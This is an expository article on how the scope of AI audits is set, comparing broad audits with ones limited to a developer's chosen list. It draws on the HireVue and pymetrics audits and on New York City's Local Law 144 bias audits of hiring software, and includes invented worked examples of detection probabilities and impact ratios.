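# Broad audits of AI systems and audits limited to what the developer considers essential

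## What an AI audit covers and who decides

An AI audit is an independent examination of an artificial intelligence system, or of the company that builds or uses it, against a stated standard. Companies commission audits to reassure customers, a few laws require them, and journalists and academics carry them out uninvited. No audit covers everything. Sometimes the developer sets the scope and limits the auditor to the properties it considers essential. Sometimes a law or the auditor sets the scope, which may then include matters the developer would never have volunteered. People who work on AI oversight disagree about which arrangement finds more faults for a given amount of money and time. Some of the disagreement arises because they use "audit" and "broad" to mean different things.

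### Evidence, criterion, conclusion

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a handbook from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives the usual definition of an audit, which applies to organisations of every kind and isn't specific to AI. It describes a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor gathers objective evidence and judges how far it meets a set of criteria. The criteria are requirements, which ISO notes can come from a law, a published standard or the organisation's own policies. The auditor compares the evidence with each criterion to produce findings, then weighs all the findings to reach a conclusion. For example, an auditor of a bank's loan-scoring software might use a legal limit on the gap between men's and women's approval rates as the criterion and a year of decisions as the evidence, and conclude that the bank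 stayed within the limit in eleven months out of twelve.

Readers must be able to rely on the auditor's conclusion. An Australian accounting standard, reproduced in *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), defines an assurance engagement as work whose conclusion should raise the confidence of readers other than the party responsible for what was examined. Assurance is the degree of confidence the auditor intends to give those readers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" for grading it.

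*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the field, holds that every audit needs a baseline fixed in advance. A search for unforeseen harms is hard to reconcile with this view, because the searcher has no criterion for those harms until they turn up. On a strict reading, such a search is research, and only a check against a known requirement is an audit. In practice people call both audits, and much of the argument about broad audits is about searches for unforeseen harms.

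Auditors also classify audits by the relation between the inspector and the inspected. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contractual partner examines them or hires someone to do so, as when a city tests face-recognition software before buying it. In a third-party audit, the inspector is at least "ostensibly" independent. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses that qualifier, and its example shows why. In 2018 Facebook itself engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess how Facebook's entry into Myanmar had affected human rights.

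Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, would not count that as third-party work. They keep the term for inspectors whom the audited organisation does not hire, such as regulators and journalists, and call a hired outsider an "external" auditor. Their usage is cleaner, but most people use "third-party auditor" more loosely, to mean any inspector outside the audited party. The audited party is the company whose system or practices are under inspection, usually the developer but sometimes a business that uses the system. With the looser usage, one has to ask each time who chose the auditor and who paid.

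### What there is to inspect

Take an invented product, a chatbot that answers patients' questions for a chain of clinics. An auditor could inspect any of the things below. Each is an audit parameter, that is, a property, component or practice that an audit may cover. (Engineers also call the numerical weights inside a model its parameters. Those are something else.)

| Audit parameter | A question about the chatbot | What the auditor would need |
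|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which groups of patients hardly appear in it? | The datasets and records of their origin |
| Training procedure | What kind of answer did the developer reward? | Source code, training records |
| Model behaviour | How often does it give a wrong dose? | Freedom to put questions to it |
| Safeguards | Does the self-harm filter still work when a user rephrases the request? | The filter and the model behind it |
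| Security | Could an outsider steal the model or read patients' chats? | Networks, access logs, staff |
| Deployment | Do clinics use it for tasks that nobody tested? | Contracts, usage logs, visits |
| Company decisions | Who can stop a release, and has anyone overruled them? | Minutes, messages, interviews |
| Effects on users | Do patients put off seeing a doctor? | Follow-up studies of patients |

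Outside auditors work with most of this material. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) write that external audits examine things such as datasets, models, technical documentation and system logs, and that auditors may also interview the people involved.

Auditors can go years without testing for a problem that isn't on their list. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested vendors' face-recognition software but, as Raji and colleagues recount, did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, after outside researchers had published their own audit. The software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. The institute had been measuring other things, and a conflict of interest is a poor explanation for the omission because it is a government body that doesn't sell face-recognition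 software.

### Three senses of "broad"

An audit's scope is the list of parameters, systems, dates and questions it covers. People call an audit broader when its scope grows in any of several ways. The auditor of the clinic chatbot, for example, could test more properties of the chatbot, test the same property in more of the developer's products, or examine how the developer makes decisions instead of testing the software.

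Mökander distinguishes between narrow and broad conceptions of auditing. In a narrow audit, the auditor gives a system many inputs, records the outputs and infers how the system works. In a broad audit, the auditor examines the developer's processes and governance, such as how it trains staff, assembles datasets, tests systems before release and monitors them afterwards. Narrow audits are well suited to detecting unlawful discrimination, and an outsider can often carry them out without the company's permission. Broad audits can trace bad behaviour to its source, such as an unrepresentative dataset, but they depend on documents and people that the company controls. Mökander considers the two compatible and would include output tests in larger audits of the organisation.

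Breadth can also mean the number of different parameters an audit covers, which does not line up with Mökander's distinction. At the DEF CON hacker conference, organisers had members of the public red-team AI models, which means attacking a system to expose its weaknesses. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) reports that the exercise covered 21 predefined categories, including bad arithmetic, defamation and surveillance. The exercise is narrow in Mökander's sense because such attacks test outputs, even though it covered many parameters. An audit that checks only whether a company's safety committee met as often as its policy requires is broad in Mökander's sense, because it examines the organisation, but it covers a single parameter.

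### Depth and access

Depth is how thoroughly the auditor tests each parameter. Time, skill and access to the system all limit it. With black-box access, an auditor submits inputs and sees only the outputs, as a chatbot user does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. White-box access reveals all of the model's internals, including the weights. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. Fine-tuning access, which falls between black-box and white-box access, lets the auditor train the model further on chosen data and see what changes.

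Different kinds of access let an auditor answer different questions, so they cannot be ranked on a single scale from less to more. An auditor who has seen only the training data cannot establish how the finished model behaves, because the same data can produce many different models depending on the rest of the process. The same is true of an auditor who has seen only the training procedure or the architecture. For this reason, Cen and Alur treat black-box access to the finished model as the minimum for a meaningful audit. They also concede that such access cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

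Cen and Alur use Facebook's News Feed to show what the training procedure can reveal. Around 2017, one of the objectives behind the feed's ranking gave an emoji "reaction" five times the weight of a "like". Facebook's own data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and a whistleblower made it public in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the procedure might have made the company justify the weighting or drop it. This is speculative but reasonable, because the weighting was a design choice that an auditor could have read and questioned.

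Access and scope therefore constrain each other. A developer who grants only black-box access excludes several items in the table above from the audit, even if the contract lists them. Researchers have begun to measure by experiment how much auditors benefit from extra access.

### Who draws up the list

A developer can set the scope of its own audit directly, in the contract, or indirectly, by having the auditor check it against its own claims and policies. The indirect route matters a great deal for the largest AI companies, because many of them publish a safety framework, a policy that states which severe risks the developer tests for and how it responds to them. An auditor who checks compliance with such a framework adopts its list of risks and so leaves out any risks the framework omits.

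A rule-set scope comes from a law or a published standard. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the city's rules specify the calculations. The audit may cover more, but the law doesn't require it. Under an auditor-set scope, the auditor chooses what to examine and may widen the list as findings emerge. Scopes can also be mixed. For example, if a law requires an audit but uses the developer's own policy as the criterion, the developer in effect sets the scope of a legally required audit.

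The Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit in Washington, published a scheme for sorting all this in January 2025. Its author, Miranda Bogen, places each assessment on two axes. One is the scope of inquiry, which runs through four bands:

- exploratory: a search for possible harms, informed by known risks but not bounded by them
- structured: a review of a defined list of harms, such as the rights in a human rights charter
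- focused: one harm, examined by several methods, or one procedural requirement
- specific: one harm, measured with a defined metric, benchmark or requirement

The other axis is independence, which runs from low (the company's own staff) through medium (a reasonably disinterested assessor, often under contract) to high (nobody restricts what the assessor may ask or publish). Scope and independence vary somewhat separately. A company's own testers can explore very widely before a release. Meta's settlement with the US Department of Justice over discriminatory housing advertisements required a narrower but more independent audit, in which a third-party reviewer verified a handful of negotiated metrics and a court could settle disputes.

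The scheme is useful because it separates who controls an audit's questions (the independence axis) from how broad those questions are (the specificity axis). The phrase "limited to what the developer considers essential" combines the two. A developer can order a broad audit, and a legislature can order a very narrow one, as New York City's did for hiring. In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) places the city's hiring audits at high specificity and medium to high independence, good for comparing companies but poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination. Bogen adds that independence tends to reduce access, since outsiders with no tie to a company can speak freely but often cannot see the technical details they need.

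### The objection to a developer's list

Raji and colleagues surveyed audit schemes in finance, food, medicine, the environment and other fields. They concluded that when the audited company selects and pays the auditor, determines the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards, the audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit", in which a company assesses itself.

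Their evidence is strongest on how auditors are paid and chosen. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when their fees came from a common pool instead of from the firm they inspected. Car owners who can choose their own inspector choose lenient ones. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient towards sites they had inspected before. There is less evidence on control of what the auditor sees, but one study of factory-style monitoring by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found that the audits missed several major violations. Its author attributed this partly to managers who screened documents and interviews beforehand.

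As Raji and colleagues describe them, none of these studies changed the scope while holding the auditor and the payment fixed. The case against letting developers set the scope is therefore an inference from related evidence. The inference is fair, because a company benefits from a convenient list of questions for the same reason it benefits from a lenient inspector. But in six of the ten third-party schemes that the survey compares, including audits of public companies' accounts and of organic food, the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. Nearly all the schemes have outside standards that help to fix the scope. Societies have long accepted auditors chosen by the client, provided that the client does not also set the scope.

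The developer's list has some merit, because engineers who built a system know where it is fragile. Bogen notes that this familiarity can lead to better-informed tests, especially adversarial ones. But insiders also tend to concentrate on what they can measure. Critics have accused Twitter and Facebook, among others, of dwelling on fairness statistics while diverting attention from privacy, misinformation and whether the product works.

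### The objection to a long list

ISO's principles recognize that auditors have limited time and resources, so they work from samples, and how they sample affects how much confidence the conclusion deserves. When the time is fixed, each parameter added to an audit leaves fewer hours for the rest. Bogen similarly points out that exploratory work takes substantial resources to do well, can draw effort away from risks already identified, and can miss the problems it was meant to find if the assessors lack time, expertise or access.

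Raji and colleagues press this objection harder than most, though they don't favor limiting audits to the developer's list either. They point to audits of companies' environmental, social and governance record, which cover everything from global warming to executive pay and whose certificates risk becoming empty claims. They also say that no auditor can audit an entire large online platform alone. They would replace the question "Is there bias?" with something like whether an advertising platform breaks a named provision of the Fair Housing Act. This is an argument against vagueness at least as much as against breadth, and an audit can be broad without being vague. A scope of twelve precise questions is both broad and clear, though the auditor still has to divide the available hours among them.

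### An invented example

The trade can be put in numbers. What follows is a made-up case, and the figures describe no real audit.

A system has exactly one serious fault, in one of 12 audit parameters, and the auditor has 600 hours. If the auditor spends h hours on that parameter, the chance of finding the fault is 1 − e^(−h/100). This formula assumes that each hour spent there has the same chance, about 1%, of exposing the fault if it is still hidden.

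A narrow audit covers three parameters at 200 hours each. If the fault lies in one of them, the auditor finds it with probability 1 − e^(−2), or 86%. If it lies elsewhere, the auditor has no chance of finding it. A broad audit covers all twelve parameters at 50 hours each and finds the fault with probability 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, wherever it is.

If p is the probability that the fault lies in the three chosen parameters, the narrow audit succeeds with probability 0.86 × p, so it does better than the broad audit only when p is more than about 45%. Three parameters chosen at random would include the fault 25% of the time, which gives the narrow audit a success rate of 22%. For the narrow audit to be the better choice, whoever picks the three has to do nearly twice as well as chance.

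The break-even point rises with the budget. With 60 hours instead of 600, it falls to 27%, so an auditor with very little time should concentrate on the favoured parameters even if the hint is weak. With 2,400 hours, it rises to 86%, and concentrating makes sense only for an auditor who is almost certain where to look. A compromise can beat both plans. At the break-even point with 600 hours, where each plan finds the fault 39% of the time, an auditor who gives 120 hours to each of the three favoured parameters and about 27 to each of the other nine finds it about 45% of the time.

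The model leaves out the time it takes to set up each parameter before testing. If setup takes 20 hours per parameter, the broad audit drops to 26% and the break-even point to about 31%, which favours the narrow plan. Other omitted factors favour breadth, because a clue in one place can lead to a fault in another, and some faults exist only in the interaction between parts. The model also doesn't account for differences in how much harm faults do, or for cases where the auditor lacks the right access and no number of hours will help.

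The largest omission is that p depends on who chooses the parameters. A developer who wants to hide a known fault can offer three parameters that do not contain it, in which case p is zero and the auditors will find nothing in 600 hours of excellent work. Even an honest developer is likely to consider essential the parameters its staff have already tested and repaired, so the remaining faults may lie disproportionately in the other nine. However, engineers also know where their system is weak, and choosing parameters on that basis could push p well above 45%. An outside auditor who receives the list usually cannot tell which kind of developer wrote it.

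## Audits of hiring software

Many employers use software to sort job applicants, and outsiders have audited some of it within a narrow scope. In 2020, the vendors HireVue and pymetrics each paid an outside team to examine one product and agreed on the scope with that team beforehand. New York City itself set the scope of the bias audits that employers must obtain under Local Law 144. Both vendors and the city used the same method of comparing selection rates, which is decades older than the software.

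### The four-fifths rule

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. In disparate treatment, an employer treats people worse because of their race, sex or another protected trait. In disparate impact, a procedure that looks neutral produces substantially different outcomes for a protected group. A minimum height requirement, for example, can have a disparate impact on women even if the employer never considers an applicant's sex.

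The four-fifths rule, from 1978 federal guidelines on how employers select staff, is a quick screen for disparate impact. An investigator divides each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance, by the highest group's rate. Federal agencies generally regard a result below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but a ratio on either side of that line doesn't settle a case. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many US workplace civil rights laws, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*, a study of New York's bias audits.

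The rule is unreliable when there are few applicants. If ten men and ten women apply and the employer takes five men and four women, the ratio is exactly 0.8. If the employer rejects one more woman, the ratio falls to 0.6.

### O'Neil Risk Consulting and HireVue

HireVue sells assessments in which applicants answer questions on a webcam and play short games. O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the author Cathy O'Neil, audited one type of assessment in April and May 2020. HireVue chose and retained ORCAA. *Industry leadership*, a post on HireVue's website, lists the audit among several outside reviews that the company commissioned.

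ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) describes an audit of whether HireVue's "pre-built" assessments for students and other early-career applicants were fair. The software scored applicants on eight competencies, such as communication and adaptability. In the case under audit, an employer ranked applicants by score, interviewed the highest, rejected the lowest and sent the rest to a human reviewer. ORCAA encouraged HireVue to choose a challenging case, because hard cases are more informative, but left the choice to HireVue.

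ORCAA began with interviews, asking several HireVue departments, a client, an AI fairness researcher and organisations that represented minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the assessment might fail them. It arranged their concerns in a grid, discussed with HireVue which ones were most pressing, and drew up tasks to address those. Its evidence was HireVue's documents and conversations with HireVue's experts. The steps ORCAA lists do not include running the software.

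The audit's conclusion was that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Much of the support for this conclusion came from checks that HireVue already ran. Before releasing an assessment, HireVue compared pass rates between groups. For example, if 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio is 0.70 / 0.75 = 0.93. HireVue took a ratio above 0.8 as reassuring only if each group had at least 50 people and the whole sample had at least 400. It also tested whether chance could explain the gap.

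The interviews did lead to one discovery about the videos that HireVue's software set aside for a human to score because they contained too little speech. These made up about 5% of videos, and analysis prompted by the audit showed that the rate differed between ethnic groups. Very short answers, such as "I don't know", were a main cause, and minority candidates gave them more often. HireVue then had the algorithm score short answers, which closed the gap in how often it set videos aside. It is less clear whether the change helped those candidates, because HireVue had introduced the human review out of concern that an algorithm might treat such answers unfairly.

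The audit left out custom assessments, which HireVue builds around a client's own measures of success, such as sales. It also left out most of the question of validity, which is whether a tool measures what an employer needs to know. ORCAA considered whether the software's scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, but not whether high scorers turned out to be good employees. It relied on HireVue's statements about cybersecurity and about whether the company had carried out the promised fixes.

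HireVue (2021) quoted the "work as advertised" sentence in its January press release and called the assessment "a representative use case", although ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". HireVue defended its wording in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), saying that the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most of its candidates take. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI for bias, told The Markup that HireVue had turned thoughtful analysis into marketing collateral. Readers had to sign a legal agreement before they could see the eight-page report, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*.

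HireVue commissioned a second audit that covered some of what ORCAA had left out. Landers Workforce Science reviewed how HireVue applied industrial psychology to selecting candidates, and concluded that it generally met or exceeded industry standards. HireVue released the audit in April 2021. Several narrow audits can therefore cover a fair amount together, although the vendor still decides which ones to commission.

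### Northeastern University and pymetrics

The pymetrics audit was narrower and much deeper. pymetrics built a separate model for each client. Typically, 50 to 100 of the client's best employees in a role played twelve psychological games, and the model learned how their play differed from other people's. pymetrics then tested the model on a separate set of players, usually more than 10,000, who had stated their race and gender. It promised to deploy a model only if the impact ratio (the ratio in the four-fifths rule) was at least 0.8 at two different cut-off scores.

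According to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022), computer scientists at Northeastern University checked that promise over about three months in the summer of 2020. Under a research contract, pymetrics paid the university in full before the team delivered its findings. The team could publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix a problem. The team used a public page, *Algorithm Audits*, to post the contract, the budget and a non-compete agreement that its leader, Christo Wilson, had signed.

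Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe unusually good access. They received the source code and eight of the programming notebooks in which pymetrics staff build models. One notebook was a blank template and seven came from completed client projects, one of them with its full data. They didn't tell pymetrics which tests they would run. Their five questions, and the answers, were these:

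| Question | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as the documentation describes? | Read the source code | Yes, for two genders and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do models take race or gender as an input? | Checked the code and training data | No, only the later fairness test uses them |
| Could a dishonest client get a biased model past the fairness test? | Supplied manipulated data on employees | No attempt succeeded |
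| Could a careless or malicious member of staff release an untested model? | Examined the release procedure | The software would allow it, but a second data scientist reviews each model and a checklist of over 100 questions |
| Does the way pymetrics prepares data distort the fairness test? | Analysed how the code fills gaps in players' results | It affected groups differently, with no substantive effect on the test |

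Wilson, Mislove and colleagues wrote in their final report to the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, that they were comfortable stating that pymetrics "passed this audit", subject to the limits they listed.

The team had agreed with pymetrics not to question the four-fifths rule as the standard of fairness, the choice of demographic categories, or the practice of testing for bias only after training. It had also agreed not to examine combinations of categories, such as Black men or Asian women. It did not examine privacy, security, other products, or pymetrics' yearly checks on models already in use. It also did not examine whether the games measure anything relevant to a job, a question the team considered beyond its competence as computer scientists.

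The audit also excluded customised models. This was possibly its most important exclusion, because customised projects are an obvious place to look for any unfair models pymetrics had released. pymetrics could change its fairness test for a particular client and even replace the four-fifths rule with a different criterion. The auditors saw a notebook from one client who had requested extensive changes to the test, but they limited their verdict to the standard process.

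Still, the scope was public, and the auditors kept their tests secret from the company. *Can AI be Accountable?*, a 2025 paper, cites the case as an example of good accountability. The way the audit was conducted deserves that praise, but its main finding was that the company did what it said it did, by a standard the company had chosen. The developer therefore set the scope indirectly.

Shorter versions of the result were easy to misread. In an Axios item that Northeastern University reproduced as *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, Frida Polli of pymetrics said the company had hired the team to make sure its tests had no disparate impact on race or gender. The team had checked the process that pymetrics uses before releasing a standard model, but had not measured what happened to real applicants afterwards.

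Neither audit shows what a wider one would have found, and the two can be compared only loosely. ORCAA collected a wide range of concerns from outsiders, tested little, and found a disparity in how the software handled short answers. The Northeastern team thoroughly tested five precise claims and confirmed them. This is weak evidence for breadth, because there is only one audit of each kind and they examined different products. But it's hard to see how the Northeastern team's five questions could have led to a problem like the one with short answers.

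### What New York's bias audit computes

New York City's Local Law 144 specifies what an audit of hiring software must examine instead of leaving that choice to the vendor. The employer must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest rate in its category.

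Suppose that 800 people apply for jobs at an invented company and its software picks some of them for interview:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 88 | 44% | 0.88 |
| White women | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 200 | 70 | 35% | 0.70 |

Overall, 188 of 400 men (47%) and 170 of 400 women (42.5%) advance, a ratio of 0.90. The rates are also 47% for White applicants and 42.5% for Black applicants, so the ratio by race is the same. Black women fall below four fifths, but this shows up only when sex and race are combined. The law requires these combined categories, and the Northeastern team had agreed to leave them out, so on this point the city's short list covers more than the team's audit.

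Many tools score applicants rather than select them. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. That share may not reflect how an employer uses the scores. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The rates are 52% and 48%, and the reported ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 65 of those are men, the interview rates are 13% and 7%, a ratio of 0.54. The law does not require anyone to calculate the second ratio. Gerchick and colleagues call the median an unrealistic choice because employers set their own thresholds.

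In June 2023 the auditing firm BABL AI did this kind of audit on the pymetrics product too. Its *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) counted every candidate with a "fit score" of 50 or more as selected.

A tool cannot fail the audit, because the law sets no minimum ratio and does not forbid tools with a disparate impact, although other discrimination laws still apply. The idea was that applicants could use the published results to avoid biased tools, and employers would then prefer fairer ones.

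### What the calculation misses

The required figures do not show how well a tool chooses employees. Software that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1, given enough applicants. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of AI résumé screening, argues more generally that fairness tests often assume the tool is competent. It uses the phrase "Illusion of Neutrality" for tools that look unbiased because they do the task badly.

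Local Law 144 audits also omit age, disability and pregnancy. In 2023, the EEOC settled its first case of algorithmic hiring bias, which involved software that automatically rejected older applicants. A Local Law 144 audit of that software could have reported excellent ratios for sex and race without revealing the age bias.

Even the figures on race and sex have large gaps. Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits from 44 reports. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex. The law requires the auditor to report the number of these applicants but excludes them from the ratios.

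The researchers calculated the best and worst cases to see how much applicants whose group is unknown could affect the results. If s of a group's n known applicants were selected and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate is between s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x). For example, if 45 of a group's 100 known applicants advanced, compared with 50% in the most successful group, the reported ratio is 0.90. If another 40 applicants did not state their group and all belonged to this one, its rate could be anywhere from 45/140 to 85/140, and the ratio anywhere from 0.64 to 1.21. When the researchers applied this deliberately extreme assumption to the published audits that gave enough information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

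An auditor may also omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. There is good reason to do this, because tiny samples give erratic ratios, but the omissions mostly affect Indigenous applicants.

An audit's numbers may not describe the employer that posts them. Several employers that use the same tool can pool their data for one audit. For example, DCI Consulting's *New York City Local Law 144 "Bias Audit" for HireVue* (2024) covers nationwide applicants to several employers between 2022 and 2024. Where there isn't enough real data, the law allows test data, which 16% of the reports used. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit whose applicant scores came from a random-number generator, so its results gave no information about the tool.

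Only a small subset of the problems that Gerchick and colleagues identified appeared to come from employers or auditors breaking the rules, so most would remain even if everyone complied.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only when a tool "substantially" assists or replaces a human decision. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer needs an audit if it gives the software's score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each. It doesn't need one for the same software if it weights all three equally and never lets the score overrule the others. Only the employer knows which weights it uses.

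In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied how this affected the public record. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. Most of the employers were companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, so the sample overrepresents professional jobs.

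| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition. Some may not know about the law or may still be looking for an auditor. Others may have kept an audit private or posted it where the students couldn't find it. Employers can also send notices by email, which the students wouldn't see. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether an employer broke the law or lawfully posted nothing. The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

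Some employers may be withholding bad audit results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule, and several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed two ratios below 0.8. Employers have a financial incentive to withhold such results. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could bring a federal investigation or a lawsuit that costs much more.

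In the later and larger collection, however, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, which a cautious lawyer might have preferred to withhold. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one because the two count different things, and one audit can contain dozens of ratios. Suppression probably happens, given the auditors' testimony, but the published ratios alone are poor evidence of how common it is.

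Some employers gave up the software, so the law no longer applied to them. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had made some employers avoid the tools even though the city wasn't enforcing it. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. This might count as a success, but nobody knows whether the people who took over the screening were less biased, because no law requires an audit of them.

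### The city's enforcement

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, New York City's law on AI hiring tools. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read policies and called the city's 311 information line posing as people with complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department received very few complaints about hiring tools and had not looked into why.

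The department had reviewed 32 companies with published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff then reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, which the department has not confirmed. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly posted. The department had mostly not used its own written procedure for investigations or the technical staff available to it at another city agency.

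Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers that had already published an audit, and all 32 companies came from these lists. Neither public body could therefore learn anything from reviewing them about employers that had published nothing. But the Comptroller's staff also searched federal discrimination cases and complaints for employers and vendors that the law might cover, and recommended that the department follow up such leads.

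The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose employer, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The department declined to research why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without waiting for a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows the department to investigate proactively but that it rarely does so. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no such power.

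Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), published in August, still lists the same three duties for employers in New York: audit, summary and notice. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) calls for a study of how such tools affect employees. Other states have not copied the audit. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's framework but requires notices instead of bias audits. Courts there may still consider an employer's own bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect in employment. It also requires notice, but in June the state postponed the detailed rules.

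### Whether a narrow measure is worth having

An audit based on a single prescribed ratio should cost little, because the auditor needs only counts of applicants and outcomes. The results should be comparable across employers, because everyone uses the same formula, and outsiders should be able to check them, because the formula is public and the arithmetic is simple.

The argument that these audits are inexpensive holds up fairly well, because employers can share an audit of the vendor's tool as long as it includes their data. In Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar*, Frida Polli, by then at the hiring-technology company Harver, defended sharing because a change to a vendor's algorithm affects all of its clients. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but a reader often cannot tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer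 that posted the report. The audits are also time-consuming for the public to use. Gerchick's team of six spent hundreds of hours finding them and preparing them for analysis, because no central collection exists.

The audits have largely failed to produce comparable results so far. The law defines each ratio by comparing a group with the most successful one, so no ratio can exceed 1. Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Auditors who can't agree on how to do a single division seem unlikely to agree on a long list of vaguer properties. The audits' scope is narrow, but the rules still leave a good deal of discretion. Cen and Alur note that the auditor decides how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also let an employer exclude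 some periods of past data if it discloses the choice.

The narrow measure's main strength is that it can be checked. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential violations, and Gerchick's team could notice selection rates that did not match the counts in the same table, because the rules specify what a report must contain. Nobody outside pymetrics can repeat the Northeastern team's work, since the code and data are confidential. Checking did little good in New York because the responsible department did little of it.

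Imagining the causes fixed one at a time helps separate them. With perfect enforcement, complaints would reach the right office and defective reports would be corrected, but an employer could still say that its software counts for only a third of the decision. If the law instead covered every tool that scores or ranks applicants, as Wright and colleagues recommend, most of the ambiguity about missing reports would disappear too, and readers would have a complete set of impact ratios for race and sex. Because of the audits' limited scope, they still would not know whether the tools unfairly reject older or disabled applicants, what happens at the employer's real cut-off, or whether the scores predict anything about work.

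Widening the scope of the audits would not by itself have led more employers to publish reports. An employer that avoids publishing one awkward ratio has more reason to avoid publishing twenty, and it would use the same definition to do so. The low number of reports in New York is therefore poor evidence against narrow audits. The rejection of older applicants is better evidence, because even a perfectly executed narrow audit would have missed that known kind of discrimination.

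Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws. Only two would expand what an audit covers, by adding more protected groups and how the employer governs its use of the tool. Three would deepen the existing test through better access for auditors, an analysis of applicants with missing data, and measures that reflect the cut-offs employers use. The other five concern where and how employers publish audits, how auditors word their conclusions, and enforcement. None would require an auditor to check that the software picks people who can do the job.

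## Audits against a developer's own safety framework

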